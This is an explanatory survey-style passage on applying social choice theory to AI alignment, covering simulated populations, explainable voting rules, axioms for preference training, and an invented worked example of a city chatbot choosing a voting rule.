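The paper's example gives about 9,000 simulated people for a population of 8 billion, but that figure corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.04$. With only 1,000 simulated people for a country of 330 million, $\varepsilon$ rises to about 0.11, so a group needs about 21 percent of the population to get its first place.

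The guaranteed quality drops as well. The theorem places people and responses on a sphere, where a response's value to a person is the cosine of its angle from that person's ideal, so values range from −1 to 1. Moving from the sample to the population can multiply the angle by four. If a group values an omitted response at 0.98, the chosen responses are guaranteed to be worth only about 0.70 to that group. If it values the omitted response at 0.9, the guarantee falls to −0.23, which is too low to be useful. These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better.

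### Representing simulations and representing people

To avoid asking all the simulated people, the system uses a cheap model to predict where each one's answer would fall, applies the budget rule to the predictions, and then asks only the people it picks. Kraiczy and colleagues tested this in two settings:

- **Political questions.** They simulated 310 Americans who had taken part in a discussion of the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, received each person's demographic profile, opinions and votes. The discussion had only four questions, so the researchers generated 1,000 related ones.
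- **Personal advice.** They simulated users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data covered 992 posts and 4,567 users, and the simulator had been through training to match users' stances and emotions.

For slates of three to ten responses, the budget rule satisfied the axiom more often than random selection or k-means, a standard clustering method, at every size and in both settings. All three methods did worse as the slate grew, probably because larger slates must represent smaller groups, where prediction errors matter more. Applying the budget rule after asking every simulated person always satisfies the axiom.

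One question was whether pension fund managers may consider ethics even if it slightly reduces returns. About 80 percent of the simulated people said yes. A group needs 25 percent to claim one of the four places, so the roughly 20 percent who said no had no claim. K-means and random selection included some of them, which gave the majority too few places and violated the axiom. A user who wants to know the main arguments might well prefer those slates. The number of places determines which minorities the answer may leave out, and Kraiczy and colleagues let the developer choose it.

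A more basic limitation is that the experiments treated the simulated answers as what people really think, so they show only that ten simulated people can represent several hundred simulated people. If the simulator made every religious participant sound more secular, the slate could satisfy the axiom and still misrepresent those participants. For the generated political questions, there are no answers from real people to compare with the simulated ones.

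The theory allows for such errors. If every simulated answer is within an angle $\alpha$ of the real person's ideal, and every prediction is within $\eta$ of the simulated answer, an angle of $\beta$ can grow to $\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$. With $\alpha = 10$ degrees and $\eta = 5$ degrees, a value of 0.98 drops to 0.62, before any loss from sampling. Because $\alpha$ is set by the worst simulation in the pool, one badly misjudged person can make the guarantee useless. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for these simulators, so the claim to represent a population is still a hypothesis.

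A developer can partly test a simulation against real people's answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,660 people answering 100 new yes-or-no questions would show whether the simulated shares of yes answers are right to within five percentage points on all 100. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the margin would be 16 points, so the test should recruit extra members of small groups. The developer would also need to repeat the test as opinions and simulators change.

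Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that simulated people are hard to validate and that accurate ones are also dangerous. Anyone who can predict how a population will respond can also search for the message most likely to sway it. Better simulators would therefore reduce the risk of misrepresentation but increase the risk of manipulation.

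### A smaller group with more time

The alternative is to ask few people many questions, as a randomly selected citizens' assembly does. An assembly of 150 people who each spend 40 hours takes 6,000 hours in total. In that time, people could instead make 360,000 one-minute comparisons, enough to measure about 20 majority shares to within a percentage point.

The assembly measures public opinion poorly by comparison. By Hoeffding's inequality, its vote shares have a margin of error of about 11 points, and a view held by 1 percent of the public has a 22 percent chance of having no supporter among the members. Balancing the members by age or region helps only with differences that the organizers know about in advance.

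But unlike people making quick comparisons, its members can question experts, explain why something matters to them, write new options and consider how one principle affects another. They are also real people, so nobody has to validate a simulator.

Deliberation also changes what members think, so after 40 hours they may no longer agree with the public they came from. Their conclusions are better evidence of what people would think with more information than of what people think now. An assembly suits a few difficult questions that call for reasons, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request. It can't judge thousands of individual responses, so a developer still needs comparisons or predictions to apply the assembly's principles. The developer could then ask the members to check a sample of the results.

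## Explaining the rule and its results to the people it affects

Assembly members who find that a model's answer breaks an agreed principle will want an explanation, and so will raters who were outvoted and users who had no vote. They may want to know how the rule works, why it gave a particular result, or what their own input changed. A developer can have a clear answer to one of these questions but no answer to the others.

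When the vote is on a short list, people can answer all three questions from the ballots. In the earlier example, three of the five raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count takes one sentence to explain. B won because it got 7 points and A got 6. Either of the two raters who put B first can recount without their own ballot and find that A would have won by 6 points to 5.

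### What training does to an explanation

After preference training, "the rule is roughly a Borda count" is still a fair answer to the first question but can be a false answer to the second. In the earlier example with four responses, all three raters preferred Z to Y and Z had more Borda points, yet the fitted reward model ranked Y above Z. Explaining the result in terms of Borda points would have misled anyone who asked why Y ranked higher.

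The reference model also affects the answer. It can give one answer such a high starting probability that it remains the most likely even when every rater prefers another. For disputed answers, a developer could publish how much of the odds came from the reference model and how much from the reward model. This breakdown wouldn't explain the reward model's scores. Most prompts are new, so the scores come from thousands of comparisons between other texts.

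Explaining what one person changed is even harder. In an earlier example, training turned a 60 to 40 split into about 98 to 2. If 100 raters produced that split, leaving out one of the 60 would lower the winning answer's share by only about 0.3 percentage points. To measure this in a real model, the developer would have to retrain it without that person's comparisons, and random variation between training runs would probably hide such a small difference.

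Bachmann and colleagues suggest a test of everyone's input taken together. The developer compares the system's output with the output it gives when it ignores all the stated preferences. If people would have preferred the second output, collecting their views made things worse.

### Justifying a result from principles

A recount shows that someone applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't show that the result was a good one. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, proposed that a program should argue for the result in small steps, each resting on a principle the listener is likely to accept. Their example has three raters. Raters 1 and 2 rank the options A, B, C, and rater 3 ranks them C, B, A. The argument for A goes like this:

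1. If rater 1 were the only one voting, A should win, as that rater's favorite.
2. If only raters 2 and 3 voted, all three options should tie, because the two rankings are exact opposites.
3. If one group is tied over everything, the other group's choice should decide. So A should win.

This explanation does not refer to points, although A also wins under the Borda count. The listener can reject any step, and the program can then try a different argument.

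Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, turned this into a general method. Their justifications consist of a set of axioms and a minimal list of applications of those axioms that together imply the result. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms, since contradictory axioms would justify any result. To find a justification, the program starts from the premise that the result was different and searches for a minimal set of axiom applications that contradicts it.

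They tried the method on all 216 ways in which three people can rank three options. A Condorcet winner exists in 204 of these, and in 168 of those 204 the program could justify that option's victory without appealing to the Condorcet principle. In the remaining 12 of the 216, the majorities form a cycle, and the only result the program could justify was a three-way tie. A search for all the minimal justifications of one result took 5 to 30 minutes. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss later presented a method they describe as efficient enough for decisions of practical interest (*A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, 2022).

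The same votes can support rival justifications. For the five raters, the case for A takes one step, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. But there is also a case for B:

1. Add four imaginary raters, two who rank the options C, A, B and two who rank them B, A, C. These rankings are opposites and cancel out, so the result shouldn't change.
2. Six of the nine raters now form two complete Condorcet cycles (A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B). Each cycle is a tie by symmetry, so leave those six out.
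3. The remaining three rank the options A, B, C, then B, A, C, and B, A, C again. All of them put C last and two of them put B first, so B should win.

Each step sounds reasonable, yet no rule can be consistent with both this argument and the Condorcet principle. Boixel and Endriss prove that a single set of axioms never justifies two different results for the same votes, so people who disagree about A and B must disagree about an axiom. A developer who picks the axioms after seeing the result can therefore often defend whatever result it likes, so it should publish the axioms first. Boixel and Endriss don't allow imaginary raters in their justifications, so their program could not justify the Borda result in the 18 profiles where it differs from the Condorcet winner.

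### How long an explanation has to be

Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explainable Voting* that such arguments can always explain a Borda result over $m$ options in a number of steps proportional to $m^2$. When many people vote, explaining the result also requires that many steps for almost every profile, at least with the axioms they use and others of a similar form.

This is because their explanations use majority margins, and each pair of options has its own margin. Each basic case in an explanation, such as "these two rankings cancel out", constrains the rule in only one direction. If an explanation includes fewer cases than there are pairs, some other rule agrees with all of them and still picks a different winner. For plurality and for approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to $m$.

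The number of voters hardly affects the length of an explanation. The explanation for a mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, was barely longer than one for eight voters. Length depends much more on the number of options. Peters and colleagues call an explanation whose length grows with the square of that number "a nonstarter" for the Pittsburgh food donation system, which applied a Borda count to hundreds of organizations.

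When a rule uses only majority results, a win can sometimes be explained without listing all of them. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) looks for a minimal set of pairwise results that guarantees the win whatever the other results were. For the five raters, A's victories over B and C guarantee that A wins under Copeland's rule, so the explanation can omit the result between B and C. Explaining a Condorcet winner among 1,000 responses takes 999 results, but one sentence can summarize them by saying that the winner beat every other response. That summary isn't available when the majorities form a cycle and no response beats all the others.

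### How people respond to explanations

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, showed 465 American crowdworkers the results of a vote by 29 people on three cereal brands. Each worker played one of the voters and was assigned a favorite that always lost, which cost them part of a bonus. About a third got no explanation, and a third got reasons that other workers had written. The rest got reasons from a program, which listed up to three measures on which the winner came first, such as Borda points or fewest last places. The workers did not learn which rule had picked the winner.

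Both kinds of explanation raised satisfaction and acceptance, closing 13 to 22 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They helped most when a worker's last choice had won. Only the program's reasons significantly reduced the share of workers who thought another brand should have won.

The researchers used two of the vote tables twice, with a different winner each time. One winner led only in first-place votes, and the other led on all five other measures. Explanations raised acceptance of both, though only slightly for the one with the most first-place votes. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept either winner, their acceptance isn't evidence that the right one won. A better experiment would include some wrong results and measure whether explanations help people spot them.

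Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) found in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that some explanations lowered people's opinion of a result. They asked 180 students in Zurich to judge two ways of spending a fictional city budget on 24 projects. The "greedy" method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares splits the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it with their combined shares. One group of students learned how the methods work, another saw how many voters got something they had voted for, and a third saw how the money was spread across districts and types of project.

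Among those who learned how the methods work, 87 percent said they understood the greedy method well, but only 49 percent said so of Equal Shares. Even so, their average fairness rating for Equal Shares rose from 0.54 to 1.03, on a scale from −2 to 2, while their rating for the greedy method barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.16. Among the students who saw the spread across districts, which counted against the greedy method, its rating fell from near neutral to −0.31.

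### Designs that leave a trail

Developers can make later explanations easier by keeping certain records during training. The designs differ in which questions those records can answer:

| Design | How the rule works | Why this result | What one person's input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | Roughly a Borda count | A score with no reasons attached | Requires retraining |
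| Combining rankings before training | A published formula | Clear for the rankings, less so for the model | A recount of the rankings |
| Written principles with stated support | A published formula | Clear for the document, less so for the model | A recount of the votes |
| Moral graph | Judgments about which value is wiser | The value behind an answer and its support | The judgments they contributed |
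| Neural network as the voting rule | No short description | A justification from axioms, if one exists | A rerun without their ballot |

Conitzer and colleagues propose the second design. Several people rank the responses to each prompt, a chosen rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the combined ranking. Outsiders could then try other rules on the same rankings. They could also compare the combined ranking with the reward model's scores, which would have exposed the error about Y and Z. This design requires several raters for every prompt.

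Conitzer and colleagues also suggest asking raters to justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn a separate score for each principle and a way to combine the scores. An explanation could then be that one response ranked higher because it scored better on honesty, despite being less polite. But raters may invent their reasons after choosing, and a score labeled "honesty" may partly measure something else, such as a confident tone.

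When the rule produces written principles, people can fully trace how their judgments led to the document. Someone whose statement was left out of Huang and colleagues' public constitution can look up how much each group agreed with it and see how far it fell short. It is harder to trace how the document affects the model's behavior, because the team left trade-offs between principles to the model. A developer could make this easier by recording which principle decided each training comparison.

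The moral graph of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman records why people prefer one kind of answer as well as how many do. Participants read a question someone might ask a chatbot and say how it should respond. A language model interviews them about their answer and writes a card describing the value behind it, in terms of what someone with that value pays attention to. Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in the same situation, and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough of them agree, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. The chatbot should follow the values that the arrows lead to.

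"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" reports a trial of a process that builds a graph showing which values participants consider wiser than others. The trial used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89 percent felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had named them as experts.

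The graph makes it unusually easy to trace a piece of guidance back to the people who supported it. But a language model conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories, so its wording may have steered the judgments. And participants rated the process and the graph, not the answers of a model trained on it, so their ratings don't show whether they would recognize their values in those answers.

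Rules that give each person a budget can show people where their influence went. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a system for community grants that issues a "voting receipt" for each funded project, showing where its support came from. The budget rule for choosing simulated people could do the same. But a receipt doesn't show what would have happened without someone's vote, since the other supporters might have paid for the project anyway. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) points out that many different sets of payments can usually explain the same result, so it proposes axioms for choosing among them, including one that gives voters in identical positions identical budgets and payments.

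### Neural networks as voting rules

Some researchers instead train a neural network to be the voting rule, so that it takes ballots as input and outputs a winner. An and Du describe two ways of giving such a network the desired properties. The designer can build an axiom into the architecture. For example, if the network adds up its encodings of the ballots before doing anything else, swapping two raters can't change the result, which guarantees anonymity. The designer can also penalize violations during training, but this doesn't guarantee compliance, and An and Du warn that these softer constraints "may fail silently". A network that violated Pareto optimality in 0.1 percent of votes would look excellent in most tests but still make about 100 such mistakes in 100,000 votes.

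Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou found that neural networks can reproduce the winners of familiar voting rules very accurately and still often violate the axioms those rules satisfy, so a network that imitates a trusted rule isn't a safe substitute for the rule itself.

Rerunning the network without a particular ballot takes a fraction of a second and shows what that ballot changed. But nobody can explain in a few sentences how the rule works. A designer could still let the network propose winners and accept only those that a program can justify from axioms published in advance. This is possible because Boixel and Endriss's justifications don't depend on how the result was found.

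### Whether explainability should count in choosing a rule

The best reason to explain a rule and its results is that outsiders can then find mistakes. The two opinion groups behind the public constitution add up to more people than took part, and readers can see this only because the team published the figures. Explanations also let people dispute the specific step that went against them. Someone who wanted a chatbot to report crimes can challenge the moderators' decision to exclude the statement proposing it, which is more useful than a general complaint that the process was unfair.

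A preference for explainable rules could lead to crude ones. Plurality is the easiest rule to explain, and Peters and colleagues call it the worst. Yang and colleagues' results partly answer this concern, because the students rated Equal Shares as fairer even though fewer of them understood it. The students also tried six ballot formats. How well a format expressed their views strongly predicted whether they would recommend it to a city, while its ease of use had no detectable effect. This evidence is limited, because the students reported their own understanding, the budget was fictional, and telling people that a method gives everyone an equal share is also an argument for it. Still, it suggests that a developer can win people's trust without picking the simplest rule.

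Explanations can also help manipulators. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* points out that an explanation of what would have changed the result is close to a list of whom to bribe. Among the 23 raters, A beat B by 12 to 11, so one rater switching from A to B would have reversed that contest. Publishing explanations only after a vote has closed reduces the danger, but less so if the same people vote on similar questions every month. Keeping the rule secret also makes manipulation somewhat harder, but it makes it easier for a developer to change the rule unnoticed to get a result it wants.

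Publishing the ballots can make vote buying easier, even with names removed, when the rankings are long. There are so many possible orders that a buyer can tell each seller to put the bottom few responses in a particular order and look for that ballot afterward. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) notes that the work it covers on justifying voting results reveals every ballot. A developer can avoid this risk by publishing only how many raters preferred each response to each other one. Those totals are enough to check a Borda count, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs or a maximal lottery, but not instant runoff, which also depends on how many raters put each response first in every round.

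## Ranking the criteria when no rule meets them all

No voting rule covered so far satisfies every criterion. The table's entries apply to the option each rule picks, or to its probabilities if it returns a lottery. "Proved" means the rule always satisfies the criterion, "failed" means it violates the criterion for some profile, and "depends" means whether it satisfies the criterion depends on a further condition.

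| Rule | Pareto optimality | Condorcet winner always wins | Exact clones make no difference | Participation | Strategyproofness | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Proved | Failed | Failed | Proved | Failed | Failed |
| Borda count | Proved | Failed | Failed | Proved | Failed | Failed |
| Instant runoff | Proved | Failed | Proved | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Copeland | Proved | Proved | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
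| Ranked pairs (refined) and Schulze | Proved | Proved | Proved | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Maximal lottery | Proved | Proved | Proved | Depends | Failed | Failed |
| Random rater's first choice | Proved | Failed | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Shares based on ceilings | Proved | Failed | Failed | Depends | Failed | Depends |

All of these rules satisfy anonymity, and they satisfy neutrality when there are no ties to break.

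Some failures are unavoidable. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and enough voters, any rule that names one winner and always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists will sometimes reward people for not voting. A maximal lottery partly avoids this problem. Before a new rater joins, the old lottery at least ties with the new one by majority preference, and afterward the new lottery at least ties with the old one. Only the new rater's vote has changed, so that vote can't favor the old lottery. Joining therefore never hurts a rater who prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better answer, but it can still hurt a rater who cares far more about one answer than about the rest.

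The rule based on ceilings has a similar condition. Suppose six raters rank four options A, D, C, B and four rank them D, C, B, A. The rule picks A 60 percent of the time and D 40 percent. If an eleventh rater joins and ranks them A, B, C, D, the chance of A drops to 54 percent and the chance of D to 31 percent, because B and C now have small chances. The new rater gains if their main aim is to avoid D, but loses if they care only about A.

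Picking a random rater's first choice passes five of the six tests, more than any other rule here, but few developers would want to use it for most questions. With 100 raters, each rater's first choice is used 1% of the time, even if the other 99 find it intolerable. Counting passes is therefore a poor way to choose a rule, and developers have to decide which criteria matter most.

Training adds further failures, because a reward model with shared weights can't score each response independently:

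| Training method with shared weights | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | Failed | Failed |
| Bradley–Terry training on majority labels | Failed | Proved |
| Bradley–Terry training on evenly spread comparisons | Depends | Failed |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Depends | Depends |
| Slack method | Depends | Depends |

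Evenly spread comparisons protect unanimous preferences only if the feature differences also have equal lengths. Leximax Copeland requires each rater's ranking to be one the model could produce. The slack method's guarantee covers only the responses in the training data.

### Who puts what first

Ge and colleagues put consensus and majority first. They accept that statistical fitting makes sense when raters give noisy reports of one hidden truth. But when raters hold different values, Ge and colleagues want proof that a method respects agreement. They start with Pareto optimality, which every standard voting method satisfies, followed by pairwise majority consistency, which some standard methods violate. Judged by these criteria, they call current practice "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". Collecting the same number of comparisons for every pair wouldn't fix it, since their counterexamples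 already assume equal numbers. To get both properties, they accept a rule that can change a ranking when a developer pools two groups that agree on it.

Conitzer and colleagues would decide which criteria matter by looking at the application first, so they don't propose a fixed order. Independence of clones matters little to a group choosing a restaurant, because restaurants are rarely near-copies of each other, but it matters more for chatbot responses, which often are. The criterion's strictness also depends on how clones are defined. They mention a looser definition, under which two options are clones if majorities compare them in the same way with every other option, even if individual raters place something between them. Choosing criteria by application fits them to real risks but gives the developer a lot of discretion, so the developer should commit to an order before seeing any votes.

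Bachmann and colleagues care most about whether stakeholders can influence the system at all. They describe a system that ignores everyone as arguably a more extreme form of dictatorship than a rule that follows one voter. They also want stakeholders to influence much more than the model's answers, including whether anyone should build the system, what data it learns from, and what tests it must pass before launch. Different rules suit different stages. For example, people could vote for a small set of tests under a rule that represents minorities, then set each pass mark at the median of the marks they propose. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses the tests and the pass marks together and guarantees fairness.

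In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Keeling ask whether the developer can justify a system's behavior to the people it affects. They reject two popular aims, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give incomplete guidance and neither takes this need for justification seriously. They propose aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process instead. On this view, an answer with majority support could still be unjustified if the process treated someone's claim unfairly.

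That leaves open what a fair process does when one person's claim is stronger than another's. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is something owed to a particular person, so it is more than a preference. Someone with a nut allergy arguably has a claim to a warning, while someone who finds warnings tedious only prefers not to see them. When two people have claims to something that only one can have, a lottery can give each a fair chance. This is a different reason for choosing randomly than matching the population's opinions, and the probabilities would depend on how strong people's claims are instead of how many people hold each view.

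These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ge and colleagues judge a ranking, Bachmann and colleagues judge a running system, and Gabriel and Keeling judge the process that produced the system's principles. A developer could use a fair process to choose a majority rule and then measure how well the finished system responds to people. The positions do conflict when most people want something that overrides a minority's strong claim.

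### The case for narrower alignment

Mishra doubts that one system can serve everyone. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* adds to the argument from Arrow a theorem by Amartya Sen, who proved that no rule can simultaneously accept every possible profile, satisfy Pareto optimality, and give at least two people each the final say over one pair of options.

Mishra's example has three statements that a chatbot could make about a political party:

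1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Rater A has the right to decide between statements 1 and 3, and rater B between 2 and 3. In Mishra's example, A ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. The chatbot can make statement 2 without violating anyone's right or a unanimous preference, so these rankings don't produce a contradiction. There would be a contradiction if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3. A's right would then put 3 above 1, B's right would put 2 above 3, and both raters would prefer 1 to 2, so every statement would lose to another.

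Mishra concludes that no model trained democratically on human feedback can respect every user's private preferences, and that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some way. Mishra therefore recommends that developers build a family of models, each aligned for a particular group or task.

Sen's theorem shows that respecting individual rights must conflict with Pareto optimality for some combinations of preferences, but not all. The conflict arises only when people care about choices that belong to someone else. In Sen's example of wall colors, if everyone picks the color of their own walls and cares only about those walls, respecting everyone's rights also satisfies Pareto optimality. A developer can likewise let users choose their own settings for private matters. This may frustrate people who care about what others read, but many of us would accept a violation of Pareto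 optimality in that case.

Arrow's theorem still applies when users are split into groups, because it covers any group of two or more people with at least three options. People in a narrower group will probably disagree less, but the developer still needs a rule for combining their judgments. An and Du, drawing on Dai and Fleisig, describe results like Arrow's as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for preference training, where the possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes as data comes in.

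Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rule is easier to defend. Two companies could hire raters with identical opinions and still end up with different models because they used different rules, and an auditor who didn't know the rules couldn't tell why. Mishra suggests listing the rule in the model card, a short public document about how a developer built and tested a model. He thinks the simplest option would be for all developers to adopt the same rule, but admits it's unclear how they would agree on one. Conitzer and colleagues recommend fitting the criteria to the application, which a shared rule would prevent.

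### Norms for a role instead of combined preferences

A deeper challenge comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who think that combining preferences is the wrong goal. The usual theoretical case for that goal is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that people share the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

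$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises. They argue that a rational agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms, and that a single number often can't represent what a person values because people may find two options impossible to compare. They also point out that raters' answers are often not the kind of preference the theorem is about. For example, most users may tell a developer that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they enjoy, but they don't show that the chatbot should write the stories.

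The alternative is to align each system with norms that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and may refuse to help harm others. They think preference training already works partly like this, because raters usually judge responses against a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

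People also disagree about norms, so the negotiators need a way to decide when they can't agree. If everyone has to consent, each participant has a veto, and the existing arrangement stays in place until all of them agree to change it. If a majority can decide, the negotiation has the usual problems of majority rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to avoid aggregation entirely, and they suggest giving copyright holders a veto, choosing raters from the groups a harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. All three are still ways of combining people's judgments, and the copyright holders' veto violates anonymity because the outcome depends on who objects.

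Their argument is more convincing as advice about what to ask raters. Raters will probably agree more often about whether a good benefits adviser would mention an appeal deadline than about which of two answers they like better. Asking about the role helps less when people disagree about the role itself, such as whether an adviser should encourage appeals that will probably fail. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the idea, proposing that the documents that govern AI models state and justify the norms for each model's role, based on fair deliberation among stakeholders. Preferences would still inform the norms, so a developer could organize deliberation first and then a vote on whatever remains in dispute.

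### Where the disagreements remain

Whether accuracy or equal treatment comes first depends on whether raters provide evidence or exercise authority, which remains disputed. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people decide with deferring to experts in ethics. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, preference training and constitutions provide neither good enough evidence nor political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree about morality. If they are right, a better voting rule alone won't justify a chatbot's answers to moral controversies, which is a reason for the chatbot to present several views.

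People also disagree about whether a criterion must always hold or only usually. Ge and colleagues look for proofs, while Bachmann and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from complex, partly random systems. An and Du add that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic, since the profiles that cause failures may be rare in practice. The answer should depend on who bears the failures. A rule that fails in one vote out of a thousand may be acceptable if it harms people at random. It is much worse if the same small group loses every time, or if someone can cause the failure on purpose.

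The choice between judging the reward model and judging the final policy is easier, and favors the policy, because users only see the policy's answers. Checking the reward model's scores against Ge and colleagues' axioms can still help a developer find out why the policy violates a requirement.

The last dispute is whether everyone needs to share one AI behavior. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. A developer could group people in advance, for example by country, or collect judgments first and then group people who agree. A dissatisfied minority could also pool its resources and build its own system.

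Conitzer and colleagues see three drawbacks to separate systems. They may divide people unnecessarily, they can conflict if they have different goals and must interact, and some institutions can't split, such as a national government whose system affects every citizen. Halpern and colleagues report a related worry that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Separate systems make sense for matters of taste, where one group's choice has little effect on other groups. Groups still need a common rule about helping someone build a weapon, because the victims may not use any of the systems.

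### Turning axioms into violation rates

A developer who accepts that criteria need only hold most of the time has to measure how often they fail. To test participation, Bachmann and colleagues would run the system on many prompts with everyone's stated preferences, then rerun it leaving out one person at a time. The violation rate is the share of these tests in which the missing person prefers the result without their input. With 400 prompts and 600 people, that takes 240,000 reruns, which is easy for a voting rule but impractical for a model that needs retraining each time.

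Pareto optimality is harder to test because doing so requires comparing the system's answer with every other answer it could have given. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sampling alternatives and counting how often everyone prefers one of them to the system's answer. The test can miss violations if the sampling method rarely produces good alternatives, so stakeholders could also suggest some.

Even a large test can't prove that a violation never happens. If there are no violations in 1,000 random tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A violation rate is more useful when it is calculated only from cases where the model could have violated the criterion. Suppose raters are unanimous on 40 of 1,000 pairs and the model reverses 4 of those. The violation rate is 10 percent of the unanimous pairs but 0.4 percent of all pairs.

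The rate also depends heavily on the test data. When panels of three raters rank three options and all rankings are equally likely, the Borda count fails to put the Condorcet winner alone in first place in 8.8 percent of the panels that have one. If 60 percent of the population ranks the options A, B, C and 40 percent ranks them B, C, A, the failure rate rises to 43 percent, because A and B tie whenever a panel has two raters from the larger group and one from the smaller. If the 40 percent rank the options B, A, C instead, the rate is zero. Support for A over B is the same in both populations, which differ only in how the minority ranks A against C.

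A benchmark built from random rankings can therefore be badly misleading. An and Du describe work by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson that measured how often rules for electing several winners violate axioms on both artificial and real data. Well-known rules often violated desirable properties on realistic data, and neural networks trained for a particular population could violate them less often. But a network's violation rate may rise if the population changes. The test data should come from the people and prompts the system will serve, with separate results for small groups. A low average rate is also weak evidence that a rule will withstand attackers, because they will look for the rare cases in which it fails.

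### A worked choice

Suppose the city of Northmere wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits. The city and all figures here are invented. Residents approved the project on the condition that the chatbot gets at most 1 percent of factual questions wrong, the median of the limits they proposed.

The city recruits 600 residents at random and weights the panel to match the population. It picks 400 contested questions, such as how strongly to encourage someone to appeal when they will probably lose. A language model drafts answers to each question, caseworkers remove any that are wrong or unlawful, and the panel ranks the five that remain. Caseworkers therefore provide evidence about facts, and residents decide the rest.

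Northmere sets five requirements that it won't trade away:

- After the sample correction, every resident's judgment counts equally.
- An answer never wins if everyone prefers another one.
- Everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer.
- An answer that most of the panel ranks last never wins.
- The rule normally produces one winner, even when majorities form a cycle.

All the lotteries fail the third requirement, including the maximal lottery, which chooses at random among answers when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality fails the fourth, because an answer that most people hate can win if the other answers split the vote. Copeland fails the fifth, because a cycle among three leading answers can leave them tied. The city also rules out ordinary preference training on the raw comparisons, which can reverse a unanimous preference. Instead, it will combine the rankings first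 and then train the model on the result.

That leaves the Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method have the same entries in the table of rules, so the city tests only ranked pairs, which it finds easier to explain. These are the invented violation rates across the 400 votes:

| Violation | Borda count | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
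| A Condorcet winner loses | 9 percent | 4 percent | 0 percent |
| Adding a near-duplicate changes the winning position | 14 percent | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| A like-minded 5 percent of the panel would do better by staying away | 0 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| Most disabled claimants rank the winner last | 2 percent | 8 percent | 7 percent |

Northmere should choose ranked pairs if it puts majority preference first, or the Borda count if it puts disabled claimants first because they depend most on the benefits. Instant runoff does worse than ranked pairs on every test, so no order of these four criteria favors it. Some of those differences are small, though. The gap between 5 and 4 percent is 4 votes out of 400 and could easily be chance.

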